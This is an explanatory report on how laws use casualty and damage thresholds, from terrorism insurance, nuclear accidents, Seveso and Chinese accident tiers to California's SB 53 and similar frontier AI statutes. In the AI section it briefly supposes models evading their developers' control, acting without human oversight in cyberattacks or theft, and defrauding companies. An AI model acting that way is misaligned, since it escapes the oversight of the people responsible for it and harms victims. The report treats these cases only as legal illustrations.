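# Numeric severity thresholds before and after a disaster: compensation, reporting and frontier AI law

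## What is a numeric severity threshold, and what can a law make it do?

A numeric severity threshold is a number of deaths or injuries, or an amount of money, at which a law attaches a consequence to a harm. Legislatures use these thresholds in two ways. Under some rules, an official uses records to count the people an accident has harmed, and acts if there are more than 50. Other rules can use the same number but require someone to forecast, before any accident, whether one might harm more than 50 people.

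In law, an ex post threshold applies to harm that has already happened. An ex ante duty applies before any harm, because of a risk of harm, and a severity threshold can determine which risks it covers. The distinction depends on when somebody must decide whether harm passes the threshold, not on when people start to care about it. A factory owner who knows that the law on damages gets harsher above some number of victims may well spend money on safety years in advance, but the threshold is still ex post because nobody has to apply it until there are victims to count.

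California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all set a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. These state laws cover frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that developers train with very large amounts of computing power. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition virtually identical to the other two. All three states use the threshold to define risks that developers must assess and manage before such harm occurs.

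Anyone who wants to defend or change that figure can look for precedent in older laws on disasters, insurance and industrial accidents. But legislators mostly set the figures in those laws for other purposes, such as deciding who pays or who must notify an authority once the damage is known. A sum that works well for dividing up a loss may be a poor guide to which possible losses deserve precautions, so it helps to know what a figure was for before reusing it.

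### Five jobs

A law can use a threshold to trigger payment. For example, a state might open a relief fund once insured losses from one storm pass $500 million. Below that sum, policyholders and their insurers would bear the loss themselves. The right threshold depends largely on how much loss private insurers can absorb, and much less on how badly the storm harmed people.

A threshold can also trigger a duty to report, which makes it a reporting threshold. In California, a frontier developer has 15 days from discovery to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The statutes define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that listed kinds of model behaviour will cause harm above the threshold. An unnecessary report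 usually takes only some hours of work, which is a reason to set reporting thresholds low.

The thresholds in the AI statutes mainly define the risks that somebody must manage. A threshold used this way is a prevention trigger. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, for instance, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The duty applies even if no catastrophe has occurred. The number limits which possible events a developer must plan for. If the worst outcome that a developer can foresee from some failure is 20 injuries and modest damage, the statute does not require the developer to plan for that failure.

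A threshold may also let an official or a court suspend an activity because of the harm it threatens. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model on a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The proposal is still changing, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported in late November that the bill was being rewritten to let stronger state laws survive it. Mistakes in using the power to suspend can be serious, because they may stop a lawful business needlessly or leave a dangerous model running.

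Finally, a threshold can change liability, the rules on who owes damages to whom. Once an accident has harmed more than 100 people, a statute could make a plant owner pay without proof of fault, or it could cap what the owner owes. Ex post thresholds that change liability rules and those that open a fund both count as compensation triggers, because both determine who bears a loss after the event.

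A law can use one number for several of these purposes at once. California's figure defines the risks that a large developer must plan for, and it also helps determine which harms the developer must report afterwards.

### The parts of a threshold

Nobody could apply the threshold "more than 50 people" without also knowing six things: what quantity to measure, which event to total it over, what causal link is required, who decides, when they decide, and what consequence follows.

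Small differences in wording change the quantity a threshold sets. "More than 50" starts at 51, but a summary can lose that distinction. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses "more than 50 people", while the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan uses "50+". Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, sets its threshold at 100 or more people or at least $1 billion. A monetary threshold also depends on which losses count. The New York State Legislature excluded lost equity value from property damage, so a $5 billion fall in the value of a developer's shares after an incident would not count toward the threshold.

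How a threshold defines the event determines which harms are counted together. All three state AI laws refer to a single incident, so a hundred separate incidents with one victim each would not reach the threshold of 51. An insurance scheme might instead total a whole year's losses, which would count the hundred victims together.

A threshold's causal wording determines which harm counts toward the total. The three state statutes use "materially contribute", which can cover harm with several causes, such as an attack that people planned and carried out with a model's help. SB 3444 uses "caused or materially enabled". A relief fund may require only that the flood caused the damage, with no link to anyone's conduct.

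A law can leave the decision to a company, an official or a judge. Under the state AI laws, a large developer makes the first assessment of its own models. The FRONTIER bill would leave the decision on a halt to the Secretary of Commerce. A draft bill from the AI company Anthropic would have the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington for a halt, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Both bills use roughly the same figure as the state laws, so they differ here mainly in who decides.

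Timing covers both when a deadline starts and how long a decision lasts. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the engrossed text of SB 315, from before the governor signed it) gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Duration matters for a halt because a finding about danger can become outdated. Under the July version of the FRONTIER bill, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only on a new finding.

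Meeting a threshold may trigger a payment, a form to file, a plan to write or a suspension. These consequences are separate from the penalty for disobeying the law. Under the RAISE Act, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply when a developer fails to publish, to report truthfully and on time, or to follow its own framework, and the Act sets no penalty for the 51st injury itself.

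### One factory accident under two rules

A hypothetical accident shows how much these parts matter. On a Tuesday, a solvent tank explodes at a chemical plant on the edge of a town, killing 9 people and seriously injuring 30. One resident breaks her back in a car crash as she flees. On Thursday, a fire starts in the wreckage and seriously injures 11 firefighters, bringing the total killed or seriously injured to 51.

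A state could have a payment rule, under which a public fund pays the victims' medical bills and lost wages if a single accident at a plant kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It could instead have a prevention rule, under which the plant's owner must, before filling a tank, identify every foreseeable accident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people and take reasonable measures against it.

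| Part | Payment rule | Prevention rule |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | People dead or seriously injured, from hospital and coroners' records | People whom an accident could kill or seriously injure, from engineers' estimates |
| Event | The accident that happened | Each accident that the owner can foresee |
| Causal link | The accident caused each injury in the count | The tank could cause that many injuries |
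| Who decides | The fund's administrator, then a court on appeal | The owner, then a safety inspector |
| When | 90 days after the accident | Before the owner fills the tank, and again after any major change |
| What follows | The fund pays the victims | The owner takes measures and keeps a record of them |

Under the payment rule, the fund pays if all 51 people count. If the administrator treats Thursday's fire as a second accident, the total for Tuesday drops to 40 and the fund doesn't pay. If she treats the fire as part of the same accident but decides that the car crash had a separate cause, the total is 50, one short. Everyone agrees on what happened to the victims and disagrees only about how to apply "single accident" and "causes". Courts are used to settling such disputes from evidence.

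The total can also change during the 90 days. A burn that first looked minor adds one if it proves serious a month later. The death of a patient already counted as seriously injured does not change the total, because the rule adds deaths and serious injuries together. If the administrator miscounts, a court can correct the total and order the fund to make the payments it should have made earlier. The delay is hard on the victims, but most of the error can be repaired.

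Three years earlier, the tank was empty and only the prevention rule applied. With no victims to count, the owner's engineers modelled an explosion and got 4 casualties on a still Sunday night, 180 on a weekday with the wind blowing towards the school, and between 10 and 60 in most other conditions. Whether the tank is above the figure depends on which of these conditions the owner has to treat as foreseeable, and so on how likely an accident must be before it counts, a question that doesn't arise under the payment rule.

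The other parts also get harder. An engineer who stops the model at the explosion will leave out the firefighters, and no model will include the woman in the car, only, at best, an allowance for crashes during an evacuation. The people making the estimate know the plant better than any inspector does, but their employer has to pay for whatever safety measures it calls for. They also have to redo the estimate if the owner doubles the stock of solvent or the town builds a block of flats across the road. Meanwhile, the owner keeps paying for thicker walls and smaller tanks even in years when nothing explodes.

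Suppose the engineers had concluded, carefully and in good faith, that no foreseeable accident at the tank could seriously harm more than 40 people. The count for Tuesday and Thursday then comes to 51. Once the administrator accepts that count, it decides the case under the payment rule. Under the prevention rule it is only evidence, because a competent estimate can turn out too low. An inspector would still have to ask what the engineers could have known when they made the estimate. A plant can also be in breach of the prevention rule for thirty years without hurting anybody.

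## How do thresholds decide who pays and who reports after an event?

Real compensation laws often use several thresholds in sequence, unlike the imaginary factory fund, which had only one. Meeting an early threshold may classify the event without releasing any money. The US terrorism insurance scheme works this way.

### Terrorism insurance in the United States

After the attacks of September 2001, insurers and reinsurers (the companies that insure insurers) stopped selling cover against terrorism. Hartwig (2013) told the US Senate that the general consensus had been that terrorism was not an insurable risk. In November 2002, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses. If an attack is costly enough, the federal government reimburses insurers for part of their losses.

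The Secretary of the Treasury first decides whether to certify an event as an "act of terrorism", in consultation with the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, according to the Treasury Department's *TRIP Certification Report*. The act must have been violent or dangerous to life, property or infrastructure, and the attacker must have meant to coerce civilians or influence the government, according to the Massachusetts Division of Insurance's *Frequently Asked Questions about Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*. The Secretary also cannot certify an act unless losses to property and casualty insurers exceed $5 million. (Casualty insurance mainly covers injuries to employees and legal liability to other people.) Even when losses exceed that sum, the Secretary still has to judge the attacker's motive, and the Act sets no deadline for doing so.

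The federal government pays for losses from a certified act only if the whole industry's insured losses from certified acts in that calendar year also exceed a threshold called the programme trigger. Congress added the trigger in 2005, according to a Treasury rule in the Federal Register. It was $100 million until Congress decided to raise it to $200 million over five years from 2016, Insurance Journal (2015) reported.

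Once industry losses pass the trigger, each insurer still pays a deductible, which is 20% of the premiums it earned in the previous year on the kinds of insurance the Act covers. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's losses above the deductible. If insured losses under the programme exceed $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible has to pay for the excess.

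Suppose an attack costs the industry $1 billion, of which $300 million falls on an insurer that earned $500 million in premiums the year before. Its deductible is $100 million. The government pays 80% of the remaining $200 million, or $160 million, and the insurer bears $140 million in all.

The trigger has a much sharper effect than the deductible. Suppose a small insurer with $100 million in premiums insured everything the attack destroyed. If the damage comes to $199 million, the insurer gets nothing from the government. If it comes to $201 million, the insurer pays its $20 million deductible and the government covers 80% of the other $181 million, or about $145 million.

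The calculation has not yet been used. Rep. Mike Flood, sponsor of the latest renewal bill, said in June 2026 that the programme had never had a claim, according to Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism* (2026).

The Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 was not certified. Property and casualty losses were around $2.5 million, about half the floor, according to Risk & Insurance's *Boston Bombing*. Claims Journal (2023) gives projected health care costs of about $22.8 million for 1,702 people, but the programme does not cover health insurance. Including those costs would have brought the total to about $25 million, five times the floor. Four people died, and their deaths counted towards the total only through any claims on covered kinds of policy. Because the floor measures only insurers' losses on those policies, a bombing with many victims can rank below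 a warehouse fire.

The low losses would have been reason enough to refuse certification, but the Treasury never gave that reason, or any other. A 2014 Treasury statement meant only that the Secretary had not yet made a determination, according to Insurance Journal's *Treasury Hasn’t Determined Boston Bombing Was ‘Act of Terrorism’ Under TRIA* (2014). People in the industry told GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that they were confused because they clearly considered the bombing terrorism. Most of the insurers GAO interviewed feared that if the Treasury stayed silent again, they would not know whether to pay claims and might break state law or their own contracts.

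Insurers care about certification even when federal money is unavailable, because many policies use it to define terrorism. A business that has declined terrorism cover usually has a policy that excludes certified acts. If the Secretary does not certify the attack, that exclusion does not apply and the business can claim for its broken windows as usual. The lawyer Eamon Kelly therefore told Risk & Insurance that the lack of certification was a win for policyholders, especially small businesses. Even without certification, insurers closed only 65 of 133 business interruption claims from the bombing with a payment, according to Claims Journal.

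The current programme expires at the end of 2027. On 29 June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it by seven years and raise the certification floor to $10 million for acts from 2029 onwards (ABA Banking Journal, *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*, 2026). To address the lack of an official announcement after Boston, the House bill would require the Secretary to publish a notice within 30 days of starting to consider an event, and would allow the Secretary to announce that an event was not under consideration. The Senate passed its own renewal by unanimous consent on 28 September (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026). The two bills differ on key thresholds, and the chambers had not settled those differences by 29 September (Rosanes, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences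 await resolution*, 2026).

### Extraordinary nuclear occurrences

The Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents in the US, makes it easier to claim compensation from a reactor's operator once an accident passes a threshold. Normally, a claimant may have to prove that the operator was negligent, and the operator may argue that the claimant contributed to the injury. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finds that there has been an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", neither issue affects the claim, and claimants have longer to sue. The NRC's *Determination* (1980) on the Three Mile Island accident compares the result to a no-fault scheme. Claimants must still prove that they suffered a loss, how large it was and that the accident caused it.

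The NRC must find both a substantial release of radiation and substantial damage. The regulations in eCFR's *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences* set numeric thresholds for each.

An accident meets the release test (10 CFR 140.84) if anyone off the site received, could have received or might receive a radiation dose above certain levels, including 20 rem to the whole body and 30 rem to the thyroid. For comparison, the usual US limit for a nuclear worker is 5 rem a year. An accident also meets the test if it contaminates at least 100 square metres of land off the site heavily enough.

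The damage test (10 CFR 140.85) concerns people and property off the site, and an accident passes it in any one of three ways:

- Within 30 days, five or more people die or go into hospital with clinical evidence of physical injury from the nuclear material.
- One person suffers at least $2.5 million of damage, or everyone together suffers at least $5 million.
- At least 50 people each suffer $5,000 or more of damage, and the total is at least $1 million.

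The total in the last condition matters, because 50 people with $5,000 of damage each would have lost only $250,000 between them.

Damage counts toward both monetary conditions if people have suffered it or probably will. The NRC may therefore have to forecast damage even though the threshold applies after the accident. But it starts from a known release at a known place and has to forecast only how much the damage will grow. If the NRC has asked the public for information and makes no finding within 90 days, the regulations treat the accident as not extraordinary, unless the NRC extends the deadline.

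A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979 and was wrecked. The governor advised some people within five miles to leave. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission conceded that the accident was extraordinary "in ordinary parlance", but found in April 1980 that it did not meet the release test.

To reach that answer, the agency's staff made assumptions that exaggerated the dose. They imagined a person who could move instantly to wherever the radiation was worst throughout the accident. They added a wide margin for measurement error and did not correct for dosimeters known to read too high. Even so, the resulting doses fell short of the threshold by a factor of about 4 to 25. The highest dose a real person received was probably around 75 millirem, less than half a percent of the 20 rem level.

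Lawyers for local residents proposed an even more extreme case, a child who stayed at the edge of the site, directly downwind, for all 43 days that iodine escaped. They calculated that the dose to the child's thyroid would have met the threshold. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied that no such child could have existed.

This dispute shows that applying a precise threshold can still require a lot of judgement. The words "could have been" exposed do not specify how unusual the hypothetical exposed person may be. The NRC also declined to treat 20 rem as a rigid line, because any estimate of doses has a large margin of error. It said it would consider the test met if reasonable calculations gave doses in the "basic range" of the figures, which it described as tens of rem. It said its discretion was wide, but not so wide that the decision became subjective. Commissioner Gilinsky added in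 a footnote that the figures reflected an outdated and overly relaxed view of acceptable doses.

The NRC made no finding on damage and did not need one, since an accident must pass both tests. Its staff had found the damage test very hard to apply because residents were claiming for mental suffering, lower house prices and lost business, losses that nobody could total without long litigation. The NRC also doubted that Congress had meant to count losses not caused by a substantial release of radiation.

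If evacuation costs do count, the accident would have met the damage test. *Withdrawal of Proposed Rule and Denial of Petition for Rulemaking* (Travers 2000), a paper from the NRC's staff, reports that insurers and others had paid more than $70 million by 2000, mostly for evacuation. That is more than 14 times the $5 million threshold. No deaths or injuries from the accident had been reported. The tests were designed for accidents that do their damage by releasing a lot of radiation quickly, but most of the cost at Three Mile Island came from moving people away from a release that turned out to be small.

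Two campaign groups, Public Citizen and the Critical Mass Energy Project, had petitioned for easier tests in July 1979 on behalf of five residents. They argued that Congress meant to separate serious accidents from events in which nothing unusual had happened, so accidents far smaller than this one could qualify. In 1985 the NRC proposed three alternatives. Two would have cut the whole-body dose threshold from 20 rem to 5. The third would have replaced the two tests with a single set of conditions, under which a high enough radiation reading could be sufficient even if the radiation had harmed nobody.

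The NRC withdrew all three in 2000. Its staff had concluded that Congress wanted to suspend the normal defences only after an exceptional event, and that a dose close to the legal limit for workers was not exceptional. Public Citizen's *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000) criticized the NRC's delay as well as its answer. The staff replied that the agency had decided on the accident itself within a year and had given the rest of the petition low priority.

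### Reporting chemical accidents in the European Union

The European Union's Seveso III Directive, *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), covers sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances. Much of it is about prevention, but it also requires member states to notify the European Commission of major accidents. It defines a major accident without numbers, as an occurrence such as a major emission, fire or explosion that leads to serious danger to health or the environment. The numeric thresholds are in Annex VI, *Criteria for the notification of a major accident to the Commission*. A national authority therefore has to decide whether there was serious danger before it applies those thresholds.

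The thresholds are low. An accident qualifies if it kills one person, or if it injures six people on the site or one person off it badly enough to keep them in hospital for at least 24 hours. The injury threshold may be lower off the site because workers know the site and have accepted some risk, while neighbours have not. An accident also qualifies if it causes at least €2 million of damage to property on the site or €500,000 off it, or if it makes a single home outside the site unusable.

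Annex VI measures evacuations in person-hours, the number of people multiplied by the number of hours. The authority must notify an evacuation, or an order to stay indoors, that lasts more than two hours and reaches 500 person-hours. Keeping 100 people out of their homes for five hours meets this threshold, as does keeping 20 people out for 25 hours. For cuts to drinking water, electricity, gas or telephones, the threshold is 1,000 person-hours. This makes it easy to compare a short disruption for many people with a long one for a few, but it treats the two as equally bad, and people displaced for a long time may disagree.

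Some accidents must be reported even if no one is injured or evacuated. For each substance, the Directive sets a quantity that puts a site under its stricter duties, and a fire, explosion or leak involving at least 5% of that quantity must be reported. An accident also qualifies if it damages at least half a hectare of protected habitat, or if it directly involves a dangerous substance and has effects across a national border.

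Annex VI also covers near misses, events that nearly became accidents. Member states should notify an accident or near miss that falls below every numeric threshold if they judge it to be of "particular technical interest" for preventing major accidents or limiting their consequences. Annex VI uses "should" for these events and "must" for those that meet the numeric criteria. A valve that fails without releasing anything can qualify, even though it causes no harm.

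With thresholds this low, the disputes over how to count the factory's victims would not affect reporting, because the first death would already have made the explosion notifiable.

### Accident and disaster tiers in China

China uses severity figures to decide which level of government investigates an accident. The State Council's *Regulations on the Reporting, Investigation and Handling of Work Safety Accidents* (2007) set four tiers, and an accident belongs to the highest tier it reaches on any of three measures.

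| Tier | Deaths | Serious injuries | Direct economic loss (yuan) | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Especially serious | 30 or more | 100 or more | 100 million or more | State Council, or a department it authorises |
| Serious | 10 to 29 | 50 to 99 | 50 million to under 100 million | Provincial government |
| Relatively serious | 3 to 9 | 10 to 49 | 10 million to under 50 million | City government |
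| Ordinary | Under 3 | Under 10 | Under 10 million | County government |

Every accident in the table gets some kind of investigation, so a mistake near a boundary sends the case to the wrong level of government, which is less serious than no investigation.

The factory accident killed 9 people and seriously injured 42, which makes it "relatively serious" on both measures. If one of the injured then died, the accident would become "serious" and the case could pass from the city to the province. The same death would make no difference to the imaginary fund, because it adds deaths and injuries together. Whether a law combines the two or sets a separate threshold for each can matter as much as the numbers it chooses.

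The State Council requires those responsible to correct their report if the number of casualties changes within 30 days (seven for fires and road accidents). If the new number puts the accident in a higher tier, the higher-level government may set up its own investigation. It may also take over a lower-level government's case whenever it considers this necessary, regardless of the count.

China has similar scales for natural disasters, and at least one paper relates them to AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI catastrophe as an event with losses on the scale of a major natural disaster or worse. A footnote specifies at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. The paper describes this threshold as consistent with the most severe tier of China's national plan for natural disaster relief and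 with California's SB 53.

The comparison is rather loose. In the 2016 edition of the relief plan, the top level of response began at 200 deaths in one province, several times SB 53's threshold of 51 people killed or seriously injured. The plan is also used to decide how much help the central government sends after a flood or an earthquake, while Zhang and colleagues want AI developers to take precautions beforehand. They compare these precautions to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. The disaster tier gives them an official idea of what "catastrophic" means, which helps explain the term to Chinese regulators, but it isn't evidence that precautions should begin at the same number of deaths.

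### Why payment figures tend to be higher

Federal terrorism payments start only when insured losses reach $200 million, while a Seveso notification can be required after one person spends a night in hospital. A payment threshold usually marks where a loss becomes too large for ordinary arrangements such as private insurance, which can cover large losses. When Congress doubled the trigger for the terrorism programme, it shifted more of the loss from a mid-sized attack from taxpayers to insurers and their customers. In 2026 Flood again cited protecting taxpayers as a reason to update the programme.

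A similar argument applies when no public money is at stake. If an event counts as an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, the company loses defences it would normally have in court, and somebody has to insure it against the resulting liability. Travers records one comment to the NRC that an easier test would raise premiums and might eventually make insurance hard to get. He gives no figures for the size of the effect, so the argument's weight is difficult to judge.

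The NRC has also explained why it did not use the dose limits from its safety rules as compensation thresholds. Safety limits include a large margin, so exceeding one is a cause for concern but not necessarily harmful. Using the same numbers for compensation would have suspended the normal legal defences after leaks that had injured nobody. Under the regulations in eCFR, the compensation levels are also not meant to indicate when harm is likely, or even when people need protection. An evacuation should start long before anyone is at risk of receiving 20 rem. In 2000 the NRC staff used the same reasoning to keep the compensation figures separate from the Environmental Protection Agency's emergency guides, which officials use to decide when to move people.

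A reporting threshold, by contrast, mainly helps the authority learn why accidents happen. Small accidents often have the same causes as large ones and are far more common. Suppose a country has 100 chemical accidents a year that put somebody in hospital, and one every five years that kills more than 50 people. If only the large accidents are reportable, the authority receives two reports in ten years. If a single hospital stay makes an accident reportable, it receives a thousand. A thousand reports take time to write and more time to read properly, but it is hard to learn much about causes such as faulty valves from only two.

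The pattern has exceptions. TRIA's $5 million floor is low for a compensation scheme, probably because certification classifies an attack, while later thresholds determine how much the government pays. The figures in the nuclear damage test date from 1968, and inflation has since made the dollar amounts easier to reach. Neither five people in hospital nor $5 million is a high figure for a disaster, but the release test makes a finding rare. Comparing only deaths and dollars therefore gives a poor idea of how hard each threshold is to meet.

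### How the count settles, and who can correct it

All these rules start from an event with an identifiable date and place, though someone may have to decide what counts as part of it. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judged that the Three Mile Island accident lasted from 28 March to 9 May 1979, when releases were back within normal limits, and that any later leak would be a separate incident. The residents' lawyers thought the NRC should not rule against the residents while further releases were possible. The Commission disagreed, because cleaning up the reactor might take years and Congress had wanted a quick answer for the courts.

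Once it is clear what the event includes, the count generally becomes more accurate with time, as it did for the factory fund, but victims need the money early. The nuclear rules address this by letting the NRC count damage that will probably occur. Even so, the agency's decision on Three Mile Island came nearly nine months after its public notice, three times the standard 90 days, and more than a year after the accident.

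Wrong decisions are harder to correct here than they were for the factory fund, because Congress barred courts from reviewing the Treasury's decision on certification and the NRC's decision on an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. It barred review in the nuclear case largely for speed. Nobody could have challenged the 20 rem figure in court as a wrong reading of the evidence.

People below the threshold keep their ordinary legal rights, which limits the damage from a mistake. The residents near Three Mile Island could still sue under Pennsylvania law, though they had to prove negligence and overcome defences, and more than $70 million was paid without any finding in their favour. A shopkeeper in Boston could still take an insurer to court over what the policy meant. These routes are slower and less certain, and some people with good claims will give up. Mistakes about a reporting threshold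 are easier to remedy, because a member state that first thought an accident too small can report it a month later, and engineers at other plants can still learn from it.

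## What do the frontier AI statutes require for risks above the figure?

Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a plan for managing risks above the figure. It must also summarise its assessment findings for the public and the state, but it may then release the model regardless of those findings. The first bills in California and New York used different figures and would have forbidden some releases.

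### How the figure came down to 50

California's first attempt, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 of 2024, set its threshold at "mass casualties", without giving a number, or at least $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, raising objections that did not concern the number of casualties. He agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but complained that the bill did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a July 2025 analysis of the follow-up bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. He also argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

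The next bills put a number on the casualties and doubled the money.

| Text | People dead or seriously injured | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million |
| RAISE Act as first passed, June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
| SB 53, draft of July 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion |
| SB 53 as enacted, September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
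| Amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |

The figure dropped from 100 to 50 between July and early September 2025, while Wiener was negotiating with Newsom's administration and the industry. Nobody seems to have explained the change. A second analysis, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for a hearing on 11 September, lists 13 ways amendments had narrowed the bill. It leaves out the new figure, perhaps because the lower number broadens the bill. Wiener did not mention the change either when he went through the main amendments at that hearing, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). He may have got the lower number in exchange for narrower wording elsewhere, but that is a guess.

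New York then gave up its own figure. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise that kept some of New York's provisions and took much of the rest from SB 53. Three states now agree on 50, but this is weak evidence that 50 is a good number, because California gave no reason for picking it and at least one of the other two adopted it as part of a package.

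### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A risk must satisfy every part of SB 53's definition. In AGORA's archived text, the definition begins with a "foreseeable and material risk". The Act defines neither adjective and attaches no probability to them. In ordinary legal usage, a risk can be foreseeable even if the developer never thought of it, provided that a competent developer would have. "Material" rules out trivial risks, but the Act leaves open how small a chance of a very large disaster counts as trivial.

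The risk must come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A model can therefore pose a catastrophic risk before any customer uses it. Storage matters because someone might steal the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run a copy without safeguards.

Under the Act's main definition, the developer's activity must "materially contribute" to the harm. One of the Act's exclusions repeats this requirement for harm that a model causes together with other software, so it adds little.

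Under the enacted text, the deaths, serious injuries or damage must arise from "a single incident". The July draft said "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Suppose a model spends a year defrauding 600 companies of $2 million each, $1.2 billion in all. Under the July draft, this would have passed the $1 billion threshold because it is plainly one scheme. Under the enacted text, the developer could argue that there were 600 incidents, each far below the threshold.

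Finally, the incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting with no meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This list excludes some very large harms. If a chatbot gave the same wrong dosage to thousands of patients and 200 died, the deaths would pass the threshold, but the chatbot would have done none of the three things. More surprisingly, the enacted list covers cyberattacks only if a model carries them out with no meaningful human oversight. The July version included a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. Under the enacted version, if a criminal gang directed a model step by step while it shut down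 a region's hospitals, the resulting deaths would not count, even if they passed the threshold.

Wiener may not have described this limit accurately. When asked in September for the worst scenarios, he mentioned models that make it easier to shut down the banking system or the electric grid. The final wording does not cover a model that only makes such an attack easier for people, unless the model has also escaped someone's control. He did say that the bill might not cover another of his examples, models that encourage children to kill themselves.

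The Act also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). This exclusion would apply if a textbook already contained the dangerous passage, but not if the only other source were a competitor's chatbot. The Act excludes risks from lawful federal government activity too, such as a lawful military operation.

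### What a developer must do about it

The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. Each must publish a framework describing its approach to ten matters, including how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects the model's weights. The developer must review these assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company.

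Under the Act, a developer sets its own capability thresholds and chooses its own safeguards. It can also loosen its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it specifies. Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though a reasonable statement made in good faith doesn't violate this rule even if it turns out to be wrong.

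The Act also uses the definition of catastrophic risk to protect employees who speak up. A developer may not punish staff who work on these risks for telling the attorney general that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. This part of the Act also covers foundation models below the computing threshold.

SB 53 does not forbid a developer from releasing a new model, even if the developer finds a material risk that the model will help somebody kill 10,000 people. If the developer's framework allows the release, the developer can publish an honest summary of the assessment and go ahead. The July draft would have required a developer to publish its reasons for deploying a model that would pose a catastrophic risk, but the enacted text omits this requirement. Other laws still apply, so victims might sue for negligence afterwards.

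SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The first RAISE Act would have prohibited a release if the developer determined that it would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", the bill's term for harm at or above its figure, according to MultiState. Neither bill would have automatically banned a model that might harm 100 people. The developer would still have had to judge whether the risk was unreasonable, presumably by weighing its likelihood and the available safeguards. But a mistake about the figure could have led to an illegal release. Under SB 53, the same mistake leads to a gap in a plan or a published summary, which is less serious but easier to miss.

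The penalties are modest. In California, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the state counts as large. An earlier version of the California law, SB 53, allowed $10 million. Smaller frontier developers also have some duties under the law, such as reporting incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them. New York's amended RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of what the first version allowed, according to Willkie (2025).

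A developer has to follow its own framework, so a dispute over compliance can depend on the framework's wording, without any count of casualties. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking this rule when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported the group's argument that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said a violation was especially embarrassing because the law requires developers only to adopt a voluntary safety plan, communicate honestly about it and not violate it. The attorney general's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

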